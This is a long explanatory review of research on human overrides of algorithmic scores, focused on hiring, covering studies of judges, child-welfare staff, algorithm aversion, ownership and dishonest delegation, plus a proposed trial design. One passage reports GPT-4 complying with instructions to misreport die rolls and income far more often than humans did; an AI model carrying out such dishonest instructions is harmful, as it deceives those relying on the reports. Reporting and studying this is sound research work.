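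The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, as in the 1,000-score example. Both groups also treated the information the algorithm used, such as previous arrests, in nearly the same way, but they differed in how they used information it lacked. Weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted misconduct particularly well. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and money.

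Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing for a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed. After a bad hire, a recruiter might similarly turn down the next few applicants who resemble that person.

This method would be hard to use in most companies. The law gives bail judges a single goal that researchers can measure, whereas an employer wants people who are productive, stay, and get on with colleagues. Companies would also have to assign applicants to recruiters at random. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to grade individual judges reliably. An employer with five recruiters could not use the method to tell which ones to trust with overrides.

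### A glitch that showed staff the wrong scores

Researchers can judge an override without waiting for outcomes if they know for some other reason that the score was wrong. This happened at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. If the predicted risk that the child would later be removed from home was high enough, the system showed a flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

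The county later discovered that its software had been miscalculating some of the inputs, often returning zeros where the records held real entries. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with the ones that appeared on screen. Most matched or were close. The rest were known errors shown to staff during real decisions, which researchers could not ethically have created on purpose.

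They could now compare people's decisions on wrong scores with those on right ones, as the 1,000-score example requires. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, staff chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the others. The investigations suggest that staff were right to do so, since the agency offered services to more than half of the families it investigated whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

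Staff seem to have been less good at resisting false flags. In the 2020 analysis, they investigated 57 percent of wrongly flagged cases, against 66 percent of all flagged cases, which suggests they recognized some of the errors. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later repeated the analysis in a revised version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, with statistical controls for month, type of allegation and staff member. They again found that staff caught underestimated scores, but also saw hints that false flags led staff to investigate families who turned out not to need it. Both could be true if staff doubted false flags more than real ones but still gave them too much weight. Only 41 cases had a false flag, so the question remains open.

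The glitch affected some kinds of cases more than others, which weakens the evidence, because families with underestimated scores may have differed in ways that would have worried staff anyway. It also exposed only one kind of mistake, since a score counts as right in this study if the software calculated it as intended, even if the prediction was poor. In hiring, the method would show whether recruiters notice that the software has lost four years of someone's work history, but not whether they notice that the formula overvalues work history.

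The researchers suggest that staff could catch errors because they still had the original records and many had learned the job before they had the tool. A recruiter who can open the application is in a similar position, unlike one who has only worked from a ranked list.

### Why good results don't prove honesty

Outcomes can't show whether an override was honest, because that depends on what the recruiter privately thought. A recruiter who shortlists the applicant with the 61.5 score purely as a favour may happen to pick an excellent employee, and a recruiter who sincerely disagrees with a score may be wrong.

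Hoffman and colleagues' own model of hiring makes the difficulty plain. A manager's satisfaction with a hire is

*U* = (1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*,

where *a* is the worker's value to the firm, *b* is anything else that draws the manager to that applicant, and *k* is how much weight the manager gives it. The researchers let *b* cover favouritism, such as a liking for people with the same hobbies, and also honest mistakes, such as too much confidence in one's reading of an interview. Both lead to more exceptions and worse hires. That is why the study concludes that managers are "biased or mistaken" without deciding between the two. For a firm that only wants better hires, this may not matter much. For one that wants to know whether its recruiters are being straight with it, it matters a great deal.

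Agreement with a tool can be just as hard to interpret as an override. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. The judges were probably protecting themselves, since they're unlikely to have sincerely trusted the algorithm more for only a few weeks. If so, some of their agreement was dishonest in the sense used here.

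But self-protection can also make agreement more honest. Albright compared bail cases with and without recommendations to judges and found that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Some of those judges may have already wanted to be lenient but held back for fear of blame. We can't tell from the records whether a recommendation changed a judge's mind or made the judge feel safe acting on an existing view. Written reasons help only partly, because people sometimes record false ones.

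To measure honesty, then, researchers need a record of the private judgment as well as the decision. Suppose a recruiter faces 50 wrong scores, privately recognises 30 of them as wrong, and overrides 20 of those 30. The share of errors caught is

20/50 = 30/50 × 20/30, or 40% = 60% × 67%.

The 60 percent measures how well the recruiter notices errors, and the 67 percent measures how often the recruiter speaks up. Another recruiter who noticed only 20 errors but overrode all of them would also catch 40 percent. The case for co-authoring includes claims about both noticing errors and speaking up, and a study that counted only the errors caught could not separate them. Researchers would also need to count overrides of scores that the recruiter privately thought were right.

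### A trial that could compare the two designs

In the studies of managers, judges and hotline staff, people reviewed finished scores they had not helped write. The methods are useful, but the results can't show whether co-authors would do better. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign recruiters to either co-author scores or only review them.

Co-authors choose their own weights, so they would see different scores from reviewers, and any difference in overrides might come from the scores themselves. Pairing the recruiters would solve this. One member of each pair would set the weights, and both would receive the resulting scores, for the same applicants and with the same errors. The only difference would be that one of them wrote the formula. Researchers could separately check whether co-authors write better formulas by comparing the formulas' rankings with those of an expert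 panel.

The researchers would plant wrong scores among the right ones, like the Allegheny glitch but at random. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) did something similar in hiring, giving 528 people recommendations from simulated AI models with deliberate racial preferences. Some planted errors should be errors of fact, such as a missing job. Others should come from the criteria, and the researchers could create these by picking applicants whom the panel rates highly but the recruiter's formula ranks low. If ownership makes co-authors worse at catching errors, it should do so mainly for errors that come from their own criteria.

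Each recruiter would rate an applicant before seeing the score. After seeing it, they would say confidentially whether they thought it was wrong, since a good score can give them good reason to change their mind. They would have to believe that this answer would stay confidential. They would then make the official decision and write down the reason for any override. The software would also log every change to ratings and weights, because a co-author can get an applicant through by changing those instead of overriding the score.

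Asking people to commit to a view first may change what they do next. Fogliato and colleagues note that studies of this technique have had mixed results. The trial could therefore ask only a random half of the pairs for their private views and check whether the other half overrode scores at a similar rate.

Finally, other recruiters would review the applications without knowing the official decision or which design the first recruiter had used. They would judge whether each score was reasonable and whether the recorded reason matched the application. This review matters most for scores that the researchers did not plant, some of which will also be wrong.

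The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers catch 30 percent of the planted errors and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 40 percent among co-authors. With the usual standards, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a two-sided 5 percent significance level, the number of decisions needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96√(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84√(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / 0.10² ≈ 356,

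where 0.35 is the average of the two rates. These are decisions about planted errors only, and they must be independent of one another. Ten decisions by one recruiter contain less information than ten by different people, because a careful recruiter tends to be careful every time. The standard correction multiplies the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of planted errors each recruiter sees and *ρ* measures how alike one person's decisions are.

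Dell'Acqua's experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* had 181 professional recruiters review about 44 résumés each, nearly 8,000 in all. If each recruiter saw four planted errors among 44 applications and *ρ* were 0.1, which is a guess, each group would need 463 decisions instead of 356. That means 116 recruiters per group, or 232 in all, 51 more than Dell'Acqua had. Planting ten errors each would reduce the total to about 136 recruiters, but nearly a quarter of the scores would then be wrong, and people would soon stop trusting the tool.

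Measuring honesty would require even more recruiters, because they can only speak up about errors they have noticed. To detect a rise from 70 to 80 percent in the share of noticed errors that recruiters override, a study would need 294 noticed errors per group. If each recruiter sees four errors and notices half of them, each group would need about 160 recruiters after the same correction.

The researchers should use old or invented applications, so that nobody misses out on a job because of a planted error. But recruiters keep quiet about bad scores partly because hiring managers question their overrides, and in a simulation without that pressure they might all be honest. The trial would therefore need real hiring managers who see the official decisions and can challenge them.

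## Does control over a score make people trust and use it?

No one seems to have run such a trial, but researchers have often tested one argument for co-authoring, that people use an algorithm more readily when they have some control over it. The participants were mostly students and online workers, and rarely recruiters. Most experiments measured use, meaning whether people chose an algorithm or followed its advice. Fewer asked people how much they trusted it, and the two measures don't always agree.

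### Adjusting a model's forecasts

The idea goes back to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In the first, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a standardised maths test. They saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They also learned that a statistical model used the same nine facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, most participants had to make one choice for all 20 students, between the model's forecasts and their own. If they chose the model, some had to use its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. Another group could replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts, and 73 percent of that group chose the model.

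Two larger online experiments gave similar results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 280 online participants, who instead used the weather, the time and the type of day to predict how many bikes people would rent in a given hour. The model's forecasts were off by about 80 bikes on average, and some participants could change them by up to 50 bikes.

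| Experiment | What people predicted | Chose the fixed model | Chose the adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first | Students' maths ranks | 32% | 76% |
| Second | US states' ranks by airline passengers | 47% | 75% |
| Third | Students' maths ranks | 47% | 70% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Hourly bike rentals | 51.1% | 73.9% |

People who could adjust the bike model also forecast better. Their average error was 109.5 bikes, compared with 128.3 for people offered the fixed model. Both averages include participants who declined to use the model and forecast alone. A third group, who always saw the model's forecast and could change it freely, had an average error of 100.0, which was not significantly different from 109.5.

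The improvement seems to come from more people using the model, rather than from their adjustments. If everyone who chose the fixed model was off by about 80 bikes, those who rejected it must have been off by about

(128.3 − 0.511 × 80) / 0.489 ≈ 179.

Now suppose that people in the other group had chosen the adjustable model just as often as they did, but never adjusted it. Their average error would have been about

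0.739 × 80 + 0.261 × 179 ≈ 106,

slightly better than the 109.5 they achieved. This is a rough calculation, since it assumes that people who rejected the model were equally bad at forecasting in both groups. Some participants did improve on the model. Of the 68 who beat it, 67 had been able to see its forecasts.

Half of Bohlen and colleagues' participants also saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's forecasts. About 64 percent of them chose the model, compared with 60 percent of those who saw no graphs, and neither this difference nor the difference in accuracy was significant. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect on accuracy, which would have taken about 1,300 people to detect reliably. Still, the result weakens the argument that co-authors will use a score more because they understand it. But participants saw the graphs only once, and nobody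 checked whether they understood them. A recruiter who has spent an afternoon choosing weights may understand a formula much better than these participants understood the model.

The amount of control made little difference to whether people chose the model. In Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment, 71 percent chose a model they could adjust by up to 10 percentiles, 71 percent chose one they could adjust by up to 5, and 68 percent chose one they could adjust by only 2. On average, people adjusted the forecasts by less than the limit. Those allowed 10 percentiles moved them by 5, and those allowed 2 moved them by 1.3.

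This looks like an easy way to get recruiters to accept a tool, but it could also mislead them. In the earlier example, the applicant who scored 61.5 stayed below the cut-off of 65 even after a 2-point adjustment. Recruiters might happily use a score they can adjust by 2 points, even though their adjustments would rarely change who gets an interview.

These experiments compared people who could adjust a forecast with people who had to accept every forecast unchanged, so they didn't test co-authoring. Adjusting a forecast is a kind of outcome control, which recruiters already have when they can override finished scores. If the results carry over to hiring, they suggest that a real power to override may be enough to make recruiters willing to use a score. The experiments don't show whether writing the criteria would add anything. Participants could also choose whether to use the forecasts,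 but recruiters rarely get that choice because the employer decides whether to buy the tool.

### Confidence after a model makes mistakes

In their fourth experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people what they thought of the model as well as whether they would use it. They assigned 818 online participants to use a fixed model, adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, or change it freely. After ten forecasts, participants rated their satisfaction with the method and their confidence that it had performed well. They rated the method again after learning their average error and earnings.

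People who could change the forecasts were more satisfied from the start, though not significantly more confident. The difference was larger after they saw their results. People with the fixed model became less satisfied and less confident, while the others did not, even though the fixed model had done at least as well. When participants chose a method for ten more forecasts, 30 percent of those who had been able to make changes chose to rely entirely on the model, compared with 12 percent of those who had used the fixed model.

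The case against co-authoring predicts that people's trust in a model will stay high after it makes mistakes, as it did in this experiment. Here that trust was justified, because the model was imperfect but forecast better than most people did. Nobody tested whether the freedom to make changes would also protect people's confidence in a bad model, which is the greater worry in hiring. Participants also saw only an average error, whereas a recruiter is more likely to remember one terrible hire who had a score of 90.

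### Choosing what goes into the model

Cheng and Chouldechova came closest to comparing the two designs in a 2023 paper also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They repeated an earlier test of outcome control and added tests of process control. Some participants could choose which factors the model considered. Others could choose the training algorithm, the procedure that works out from past cases how much each factor should count.

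People were more willing to use the model when they could choose its training algorithm, but not when they could choose the factors. Giving people both process and outcome control reduced their aversion no more than giving them either one alone.

This result raises doubts about co-author designs, because recruiters who help to write a score usually choose its criteria, which resembles the kind of control that didn't help. Customers of Greenhouse and Hirevire, for instance, set criteria and weights but don't choose training algorithms. The comparison is loose, though, because participants couldn't set weights by hand, so the experiment provides little evidence about tools that let recruiters do so. The online workers may also have had no strong views about which factors belonged in the model, while a recruiter who has filled the same job for years probably has some.

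The result for combining both kinds of control may matter more to employers, because most hiring tools let recruiters override scores and so already give them some outcome control. If hiring works like the experiment, letting these recruiters write the criteria too won't make them more willing to use the scores. It might still produce better scores or more honest overrides, but the experiment didn't test either.

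The paper also makes the original effect look less certain, because its results only partly confirmed the earlier findings on outcome control. Cheng and Chouldechova recruited participants on both Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and their 2022 workshop paper on the same research discusses how hard such studies are to replicate. Bohlen and colleagues' clear replication used only Prolific.

Research on business forecasting supports process control more strongly. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* cites studies in which people who could choose a forecasting model and its settings were more satisfied and later adjusted its forecasts less. They did not always find the best model, but they were good at avoiding the worst. Choosing a model's settings is more like setting a score's weights than choosing a list of factors is, so these studies give some support for letting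 recruiters set the weights. The drop in adjustments is harder to interpret, as is a low override rate.

### Adding workers' own forecasts to the advice

In another co-author design, the recruiter's own rating counts towards the total score. Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, tested something similar with employees of a company that runs drinks vending machines in and around Tokyo. Each week, an algorithm chose the products for every machine, then learned from the sales. In simulations, it could increase revenue.

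The algorithm didn't increase revenue in practice, because on average the workers did not follow it. They were more willing to follow it when it took their own sales forecasts into account. According to a summary published by the business school at HKUST, a Hong Kong university, this effect was slight, and including the forecasts helped more with experienced workers. That comparison was not part of the randomised experiment, so experienced workers may have differed in other ways.

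The workers were doing their own jobs and loading real products, so the result is more relevant to recruiters than one from an online forecasting game. But it concerns use and doesn't show that the workers trusted the algorithm more. Including a worker's forecast moves the advice towards what that worker already wanted to do, just as a recruiter's rating pulls an applicant's total towards the recruiter's own view. Some workers will then follow the advice even though their opinion of the algorithm hasn't changed.

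Researchers could separate this effect from any feeling of ownership by giving all participants advice that already includes their own forecasts, but telling only half of them that it does. If those who are told follow the advice more often, the feeling of having contributed must matter.

*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment that compared the accuracy of three ways of forecasting demand for about 1,888 retail products, with people playing no part, adjusting the software's forecasts, or playing a larger role. Human involvement helped most with long-term forecasts when uncertainty was low, and least with short-term forecasts when uncertainty was high. Hiring also involves long-term predictions, but with high uncertainty, so it isn't clear which result applies. The experiment did not measure whether people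 trusted the forecasts.

### When people use a model more but forecast worse

More use does not guarantee better decisions. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave Dietvorst and colleagues' maths-test task to 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students. Participants chose whether to get recommendations from the model or from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could change it as much as they liked.

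Participants chose the model 66 percent of the time even when they couldn't change its recommendations, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. Those who could make changes also rated their confidence in their forecasts higher, at 48 out of 100 rather than 41. But their forecasts were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4. An employer that relied on their confidence ratings would have wrongly concluded that the extra control improved their forecasts.

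People were also bad at spotting the worst recommendations. They changed 64 percent of those with smaller errors but only 60 percent of those that were wrong by 26 percentiles or more, and they changed the latter by less. Sele and Chugunova see this as a failure to act as an emergency brake. That is a little harsh, because participants had only the facts the model had already used and couldn't tell when a student had done far better than those facts suggested. Recruiters who read only the CV that the software scored are in much the same position, but those who have interviewed the applicant have information the software may lack.

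The experiment also sometimes gave participants recommendations from the source they had not chosen. They were no better or worse at correcting these than at correcting recommendations from the source they preferred. Choosing a source therefore did not seem to make people more careful or more defensive in this experiment, though picking one of two sources is a very weak form of authorship.

Control improved accuracy in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments but reduced it in Sele and Chugunova's, on the same task, probably because of what people did without it. Dietvorst's participants could reject the model and forecast alone, which most did badly, so anything that persuaded them to use the model helped. Sele and Chugunova's participants all received a decent recommendation, so their changes could only make it better or worse.

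Figures from the second half of Dietvorst and colleagues' fourth experiment give an idea of the trade-off. People who used the model unchanged were off by 18.20 percentiles on average, people who changed it freely by 20.25, and people who forecast alone by 24.50. Free adjustment therefore costs 2.05 percentiles for each person who would have used the fixed model anyway, and gains 4.25 for each person who would have ignored it. To break even, it has to win over

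2.05 / 4.25 ≈ 0.48

new users for every existing one. In the third experiment, adjustable models raised use from 47 to 70 percent, or 0.49 new users for every existing one. Free adjustment that was equally persuasive would barely pay for itself. Adjustment by up to 10 percentiles would do better, since people who chose that method were off by only 17.90. Participants picked their own methods at this stage, so some of these differences may reflect who picked what.

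A cap on adjustments suits situations in which people have no information that the model lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments improved the forecasts but their small ones did not, so a cap would have blocked the useful changes. A recruiter who learns in an interview that the software missed one of the candidate's past jobs also needs to make a large change.

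The sum also depends on how many recruiters would ignore the scores if they had no control, and experiments give conflicting results on how common algorithm aversion is. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people who identified aircraft with advice from an AI rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Participants from the general public and from West Point, the US military academy, both rejected about 45 percent of correct advice. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) found little sign that people avoid algorithms by default. In its three experiments, 841 people compared human and algorithmic decision-makers that offered different amounts of control and different benefits, in financial and romantic settings. Both control and benefits mattered, and their relative importance depended on the setting.

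Schaap and colleagues measured what people said they preferred. Their paper cites earlier research in which people's preference for human advice did not predict whether they used it. So a recruiter who says in a survey that they prefer more control might still follow a fixed score as often as a score they had more control over.

### When giving feedback lowers trust

So far, control has mostly made people think better of a model, but *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found the opposite. People who gave the system feedback trusted it less and thought it less accurate than those who did not, whether or not the system improved in response.

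One possible reason is that people notice and remember mistakes they have to correct, but might let them pass if they were only watching. Lower trust could be healthy if people had trusted the system too much before. But people still rated the system lower when their feedback appeared to improve it, which should have restored some of their trust.

This experiment suggests that recruiters could trust a tool less after correcting it, even if their corrections improve it. Hiring vendors often promote feedback on the theory that recruiters will like a tool that learns from them. In related experiments, trust fell when people corrected answers that were objectively right or wrong, but not when they gave feedback on matters of opinion. A hiring score involves both, since whether the software overlooked a previous job is a question of fact, while how much experience should count is partly a matter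 of opinion. Recruiters who keep correcting misread CVs might therefore lose trust in a tool, while those who only set its weights do not. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments was scoring job applicants.

The result also helps explain why experiments on "control" seem to contradict each other. Dietvorst's participants could change a forecast that determined their own pay, and the change took effect at once. People who give feedback are asked to improve a system and may see no benefit from their effort. Co-authoring a score can feel like either, depending on whether recruiters see the ranking change when they adjust a weight.

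### How a co-author becomes "just a reviewer"

Unlike the experiments described so far, *Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024) measured psychological ownership, the feeling that is supposed to connect control with trust. In this study of AI-assisted writing, twelve computer-science researchers, nearly all doctoral students, used a seven-step tool to write the opening post of a social media thread about a technical topic. At each step, the software suggested examples or anecdotes, and the user could accept them, edit them, or rewrite the instructions that produced them. Each person wrote ten of these posts over three weeks.

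After each session, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they felt a strong sense of ownership over the post, "reflecting my personal style, effort, and creativity." Their average rating rose from 4.28 before they had become familiar with the tool to 5.21 afterwards. A single statement is a crude measure, and this one combines style, effort and creativity, so someone who worked hard on a post that didn't sound like them would not know how to answer. It also asks about ownership of the finished text, not the tool. A recruiter might similarly feel ownership of a shortlist but not of the formula behind it.

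The average combines very different experiences. Four people became more involved as they learned to edit the instructions, and felt more ownership. Two did less but still felt in charge because they chose among the suggestions. Another two saw no change over time. The remaining four let the software do more of the work, felt less ownership, and came to see themselves as "just a reviewer," in Long and colleagues' words.

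Two of those four also said they had come to trust the system more. They seem to have trusted it because it worked well, contributed less because they trusted it, and then felt that the result was less theirs, so their trust did not come from ownership. This is only two people, and the study had no comparison group, but it suggests that a survey could find high trust among recruiters who have stopped taking part.

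Reviewing did not always reduce ownership, either. One participant said that reading every sentence and choosing the one she agreed with was enough to make her feel that she owned it. A recruiter who reads each application closely might feel the same about a decision based on a finished score, while one who clicks through a set of suggested criteria might not.

Recruiters who are meant to co-author a score may do so only for the first few weeks. A recruiter who argues over every weight for the first vacancy may reuse the same weights for the tenth without opening them. Their job title and software settings would still identify them as a co-author. The tool's log would be more informative, because it could show when they last changed a criterion and whether they looked at the resulting ranking before approving it.

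## Are people more honest when they have a hand in the score?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people who help make a score override it more honestly than people who only review it. Researchers have studied parts of the question in other settings. Some have measured how honest people are when they tell a machine what to report, or whether they reject good advice to impress an employer. Others have compared what doctors and bank staff recorded with what happened later. The bank studies are closest to hiring because some of the staff could both contribute to a score and override it.

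### Telling a machine what to report

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, measured cheating with a die-rolling task common in psychology and economics. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so someone who claimed ten sixes got 60 cents. The first study had 597 participants in four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to let a machine report for them, and each group instructed it in a different way: by writing rules, choosing training data or setting a goal.

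People who wrote rules had to state what the machine should report for each of the six rolls, so anyone who wanted to cheat had to write out the lie. People who chose training data picked one of three sets of examples, in which the reports were always true, sometimes too high, or always six. People who set a goal turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people did the same task, but those offered a machine could instead report the rolls themselves. About half of them chose the machine, and the second study's results below cover only that half.

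| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for a machine | About 75% |
| Chose training data for a machine | About 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | 12–16% |

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain these results. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group how a machine trained on each set of examples would behave, the most common answers were correct. Results were also similar when the dial had different labels. The researchers think vague instructions let people profit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat, which makes it easier to keep thinking of themselves as honest.

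Honesty also fell among people who wrote rules, which the researchers didn't expect, because a rule such as "report a six when the die shows two" is plainly dishonest. Vague instructions can't be the whole explanation, then. Delegating the task may make cheating easier even when the instructions are explicit.

Each way of instructing the machine has a rough equivalent in hiring. Recruiters can set criteria and weights, supply profiles of successful employees as examples, or ask a tool to find "high performers" and let it choose the method. If recruiters behave like the participants, explicit criteria should produce more honest scores than examples, and a broad goal should produce the least honest ones. But weights are vaguer than the rules in the experiment. A recruiter might make work samples 35 percent of the total for a good reason or to help a friend, and a reviewer couldn't tell which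 from the number alone.

Die rolls also differ from hiring. The participants knew the true number and earned money by misreporting it, whereas recruiters rarely know what an applicant's score should be and may gain nothing by changing it. Nobody in the experiment reviewed a report that a machine had already produced. The experiment compared ways of instructing a machine with each other and with reporting the roll alone, so it can't show whether co-authors are more or less honest than reviewers. The results do suggest that employers who want recruiters to help make the score should think carefully about what recruiters can control.

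Some hiring tools, including Greenhouse's assistant, turn a plain description of a job into criteria. In a similar setup, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in their own words for both a human agent and an AI agent. By their own account, participants asked for at least some cheating about a quarter of the time, but independent raters who read the instructions put the figure at 40 percent. The study found no clear sign that people asked the AI agent to cheat more than they asked the human agent to.

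However, human agents were much less likely than GPT-4 to carry out fully dishonest instructions. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that humans complied 42 percent of the time, even though they could earn a bonus by doing so, while GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time. In a similar task about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26 and 61 percent. The language models in these experiments are now several generations old, so current ones may refuse more often.

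If a recruiter asks a colleague to write requirements that only one applicant can meet, the colleague may question the request, whereas software might just write them. The most effective safeguard Köbis and colleagues tried was to add an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of each user's instructions. A hiring assistant could include a similar ban on criteria written to fit a particular person, although nobody seems to have tested one.

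### Overriding a score to look skilled

Recruiters can also be dishonest by overriding a score that they think is right. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, uses a mathematical model to explain why a sensible person might do this. In the model, a worker predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will happen. The worker has some private information, and an algorithm makes a recommendation. Half of all workers are skilled and half are unskilled. Their own information is right with probability *v*ₕ if they are skilled and *v*ₗ if they are not, and the algorithm is right with probability *α*, where

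*v*ₗ < *α* < *v*ₕ.

Workers know how skilled they are, but their manager does not. The manager judges whether a worker is skilled from the recommendation, the worker's prediction and, eventually, the outcome. The worker wants that judgment to be as favourable as possible.

The company would do best if unskilled workers always followed the algorithm and skilled workers relied on their own information. But if only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, every override would prove skill, and unskilled workers would start overriding it too. They would continue until overriding the algorithm impressed the manager no more, on average, than following it. Weitzner shows that in the only informative equilibrium, skilled workers always report what they believe, while unskilled workers sometimes override the algorithm when they disagree with it.

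Suppose skilled workers are right 80 percent of the time, the algorithm 70 percent and unskilled workers 60 percent. When an unskilled worker's information contradicts the algorithm, the chance that the worker is right is

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 39%,

so the worker should give way. Solving the model with these numbers shows that unskilled workers override the algorithm in about 89 percent of such cases. The manager, who began by thinking there was a 50 percent chance that the worker was skilled, then believes the following:

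| Manager's estimate that the worker is skilled | Prediction was right | Prediction was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worker overrode the algorithm | 60% | 36% |
| Worker followed the algorithm | 55% | 30% |

Given the same result, a worker who overrode the algorithm looks better than one who followed it. Overriding is more likely to turn out wrong, however, and for an unskilled worker the two effects cancel out:

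0.39 × 0.60 + 0.61 × 0.36 ≈ 0.39 × 0.30 + 0.61 × 0.55 ≈ 0.45.

This makes the company's decisions less accurate than they could be. Unskilled workers are now right only 61 percent of the time, when following the algorithm would have made them right 70 percent of the time. Average accuracy across both groups is 70.6 percent, barely better than using the algorithm alone, although 75 percent was possible.

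In the model, workers override the algorithm more often when it is less accurate. Overriding it then sacrifices less accuracy, and skilled workers do so more often, which makes an override a more convincing sign of skill. Hiring scores are far from perfect, so this could matter for recruiters. But the model assumes that the manager always learns the outcome, and employers seldom find out how a rejected applicant would have done.

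The workers in Weitzner's model are reviewers, because the model assumes that their skill does not affect the algorithm's accuracy. A recruiter who helped write the formula gets some of the credit when the score proves right, and so has less need to override it to look skilled. But an override also suggests that the recruiter's own formula was poor, which is a reason to keep quiet about real mistakes. Concern for reputation might therefore lead reviewers to override too often and co-authors too rarely. Weitzner does not model co-authors, and no experiment seems to have tested this.

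There is good evidence that workers worry about being seen to rely on AI. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to identify objects in 50 blurred images. For each image, they chose one of 16 categories and then saw an AI's answer. If the AI disagreed, they could keep their own answer or switch. They knew the AI was right 85 percent of the time, and none of them did better alone.

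A human resources specialist would then rate the workers, and Almog offered some of them the same job again at double the pay. The specialist would see how accurate each worker had been and, for two-thirds of them, how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to favour whoever was likely to be most accurate if they repeated the task with the same AI.

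Even so, people switched to the AI's answer less often when the specialist could see them do it. When the AI disagreed with them, they accepted its answer about 56 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent when their switching was private. Their final accuracy was also lower, at 76.4 percent compared with 79.1 percent. They were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes, and their additional rejections were about as useful as random ones. When Almog randomly cancelled some of the private group's switches to match the lower rate, the AI improved that group's accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, compared with 20.3 points for the observed group.

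The workers were probably right to expect some disapproval. Almog later asked 93 of those who returned to rate other workers, and gave them a financial reason to favour accurate ones. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's rating by about one point, but an extra percentage point of switching to the AI lowered it by 0.36. Almog's own model shows what such a penalty can do. Without one, workers should switch whenever their confidence in their own answer is below the AI's accuracy, 0.85. With a penalty of 0.36, they get the best rating by switching only when their confidence is below

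0.85 − 0.36 = 0.49.

Someone who is 60 percent sure would then keep their own answer, even though they know the AI's is more likely to be right. This assumes workers expected the specialist to judge them the way they judged each other.

Almog also tried to find out what the workers feared. They chose which of three strengths their public feedback would emphasise. Among those whose switching was private, 12 percent chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 26 percent of those told that the feedback would also reveal whether they used the AI more than average. But Almog had also reminded the second group that heavy use might worry future employers, which may have influenced their choice. Assuring workers that the specialist already knew about their good record did not make them more willing to use the AI.

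Almog didn't ask workers which answer they privately thought was right, so some of the rejections may have been sincere. But the experiment suggests that when employers show managers how often each recruiter agrees with the score, recruiters who expect managers to think less of them for agreeing may override scores they believe. Scrutiny can also have the opposite effect, as it did for the judges who followed more recommendations to detain defendants just before elections. The effect depends largely on who is watching and what the person being watched expects them to dislike.

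### When software checks what people report

An employer could try to keep recruiters honest by using software to check their ratings and reasons. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, tested whether people lie more when a machine does the checking. They had 170 students at a German university each draw a card numbered from one to six and report the number privately. One student in each session won €15 times the number they reported. The researchers had secretly made 95 of the 100 cards twos, so they could be fairly sure that anyone who reported a higher number was lying.

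The winner might then face a check, which was more likely the higher the reported number. A winner who drew a two and reported a six had a 60 percent chance of a check and, if checked, a two-thirds chance of a penalty that reduced the prize from €90 to €15. On average, this winner would receive

0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15 = €60,

twice the €30 for telling the truth. In some groups a person carried out the check, and in others a computer did. Some groups knew the rules in advance, while others knew only that someone or something would decide whether to check and penalise the winner.

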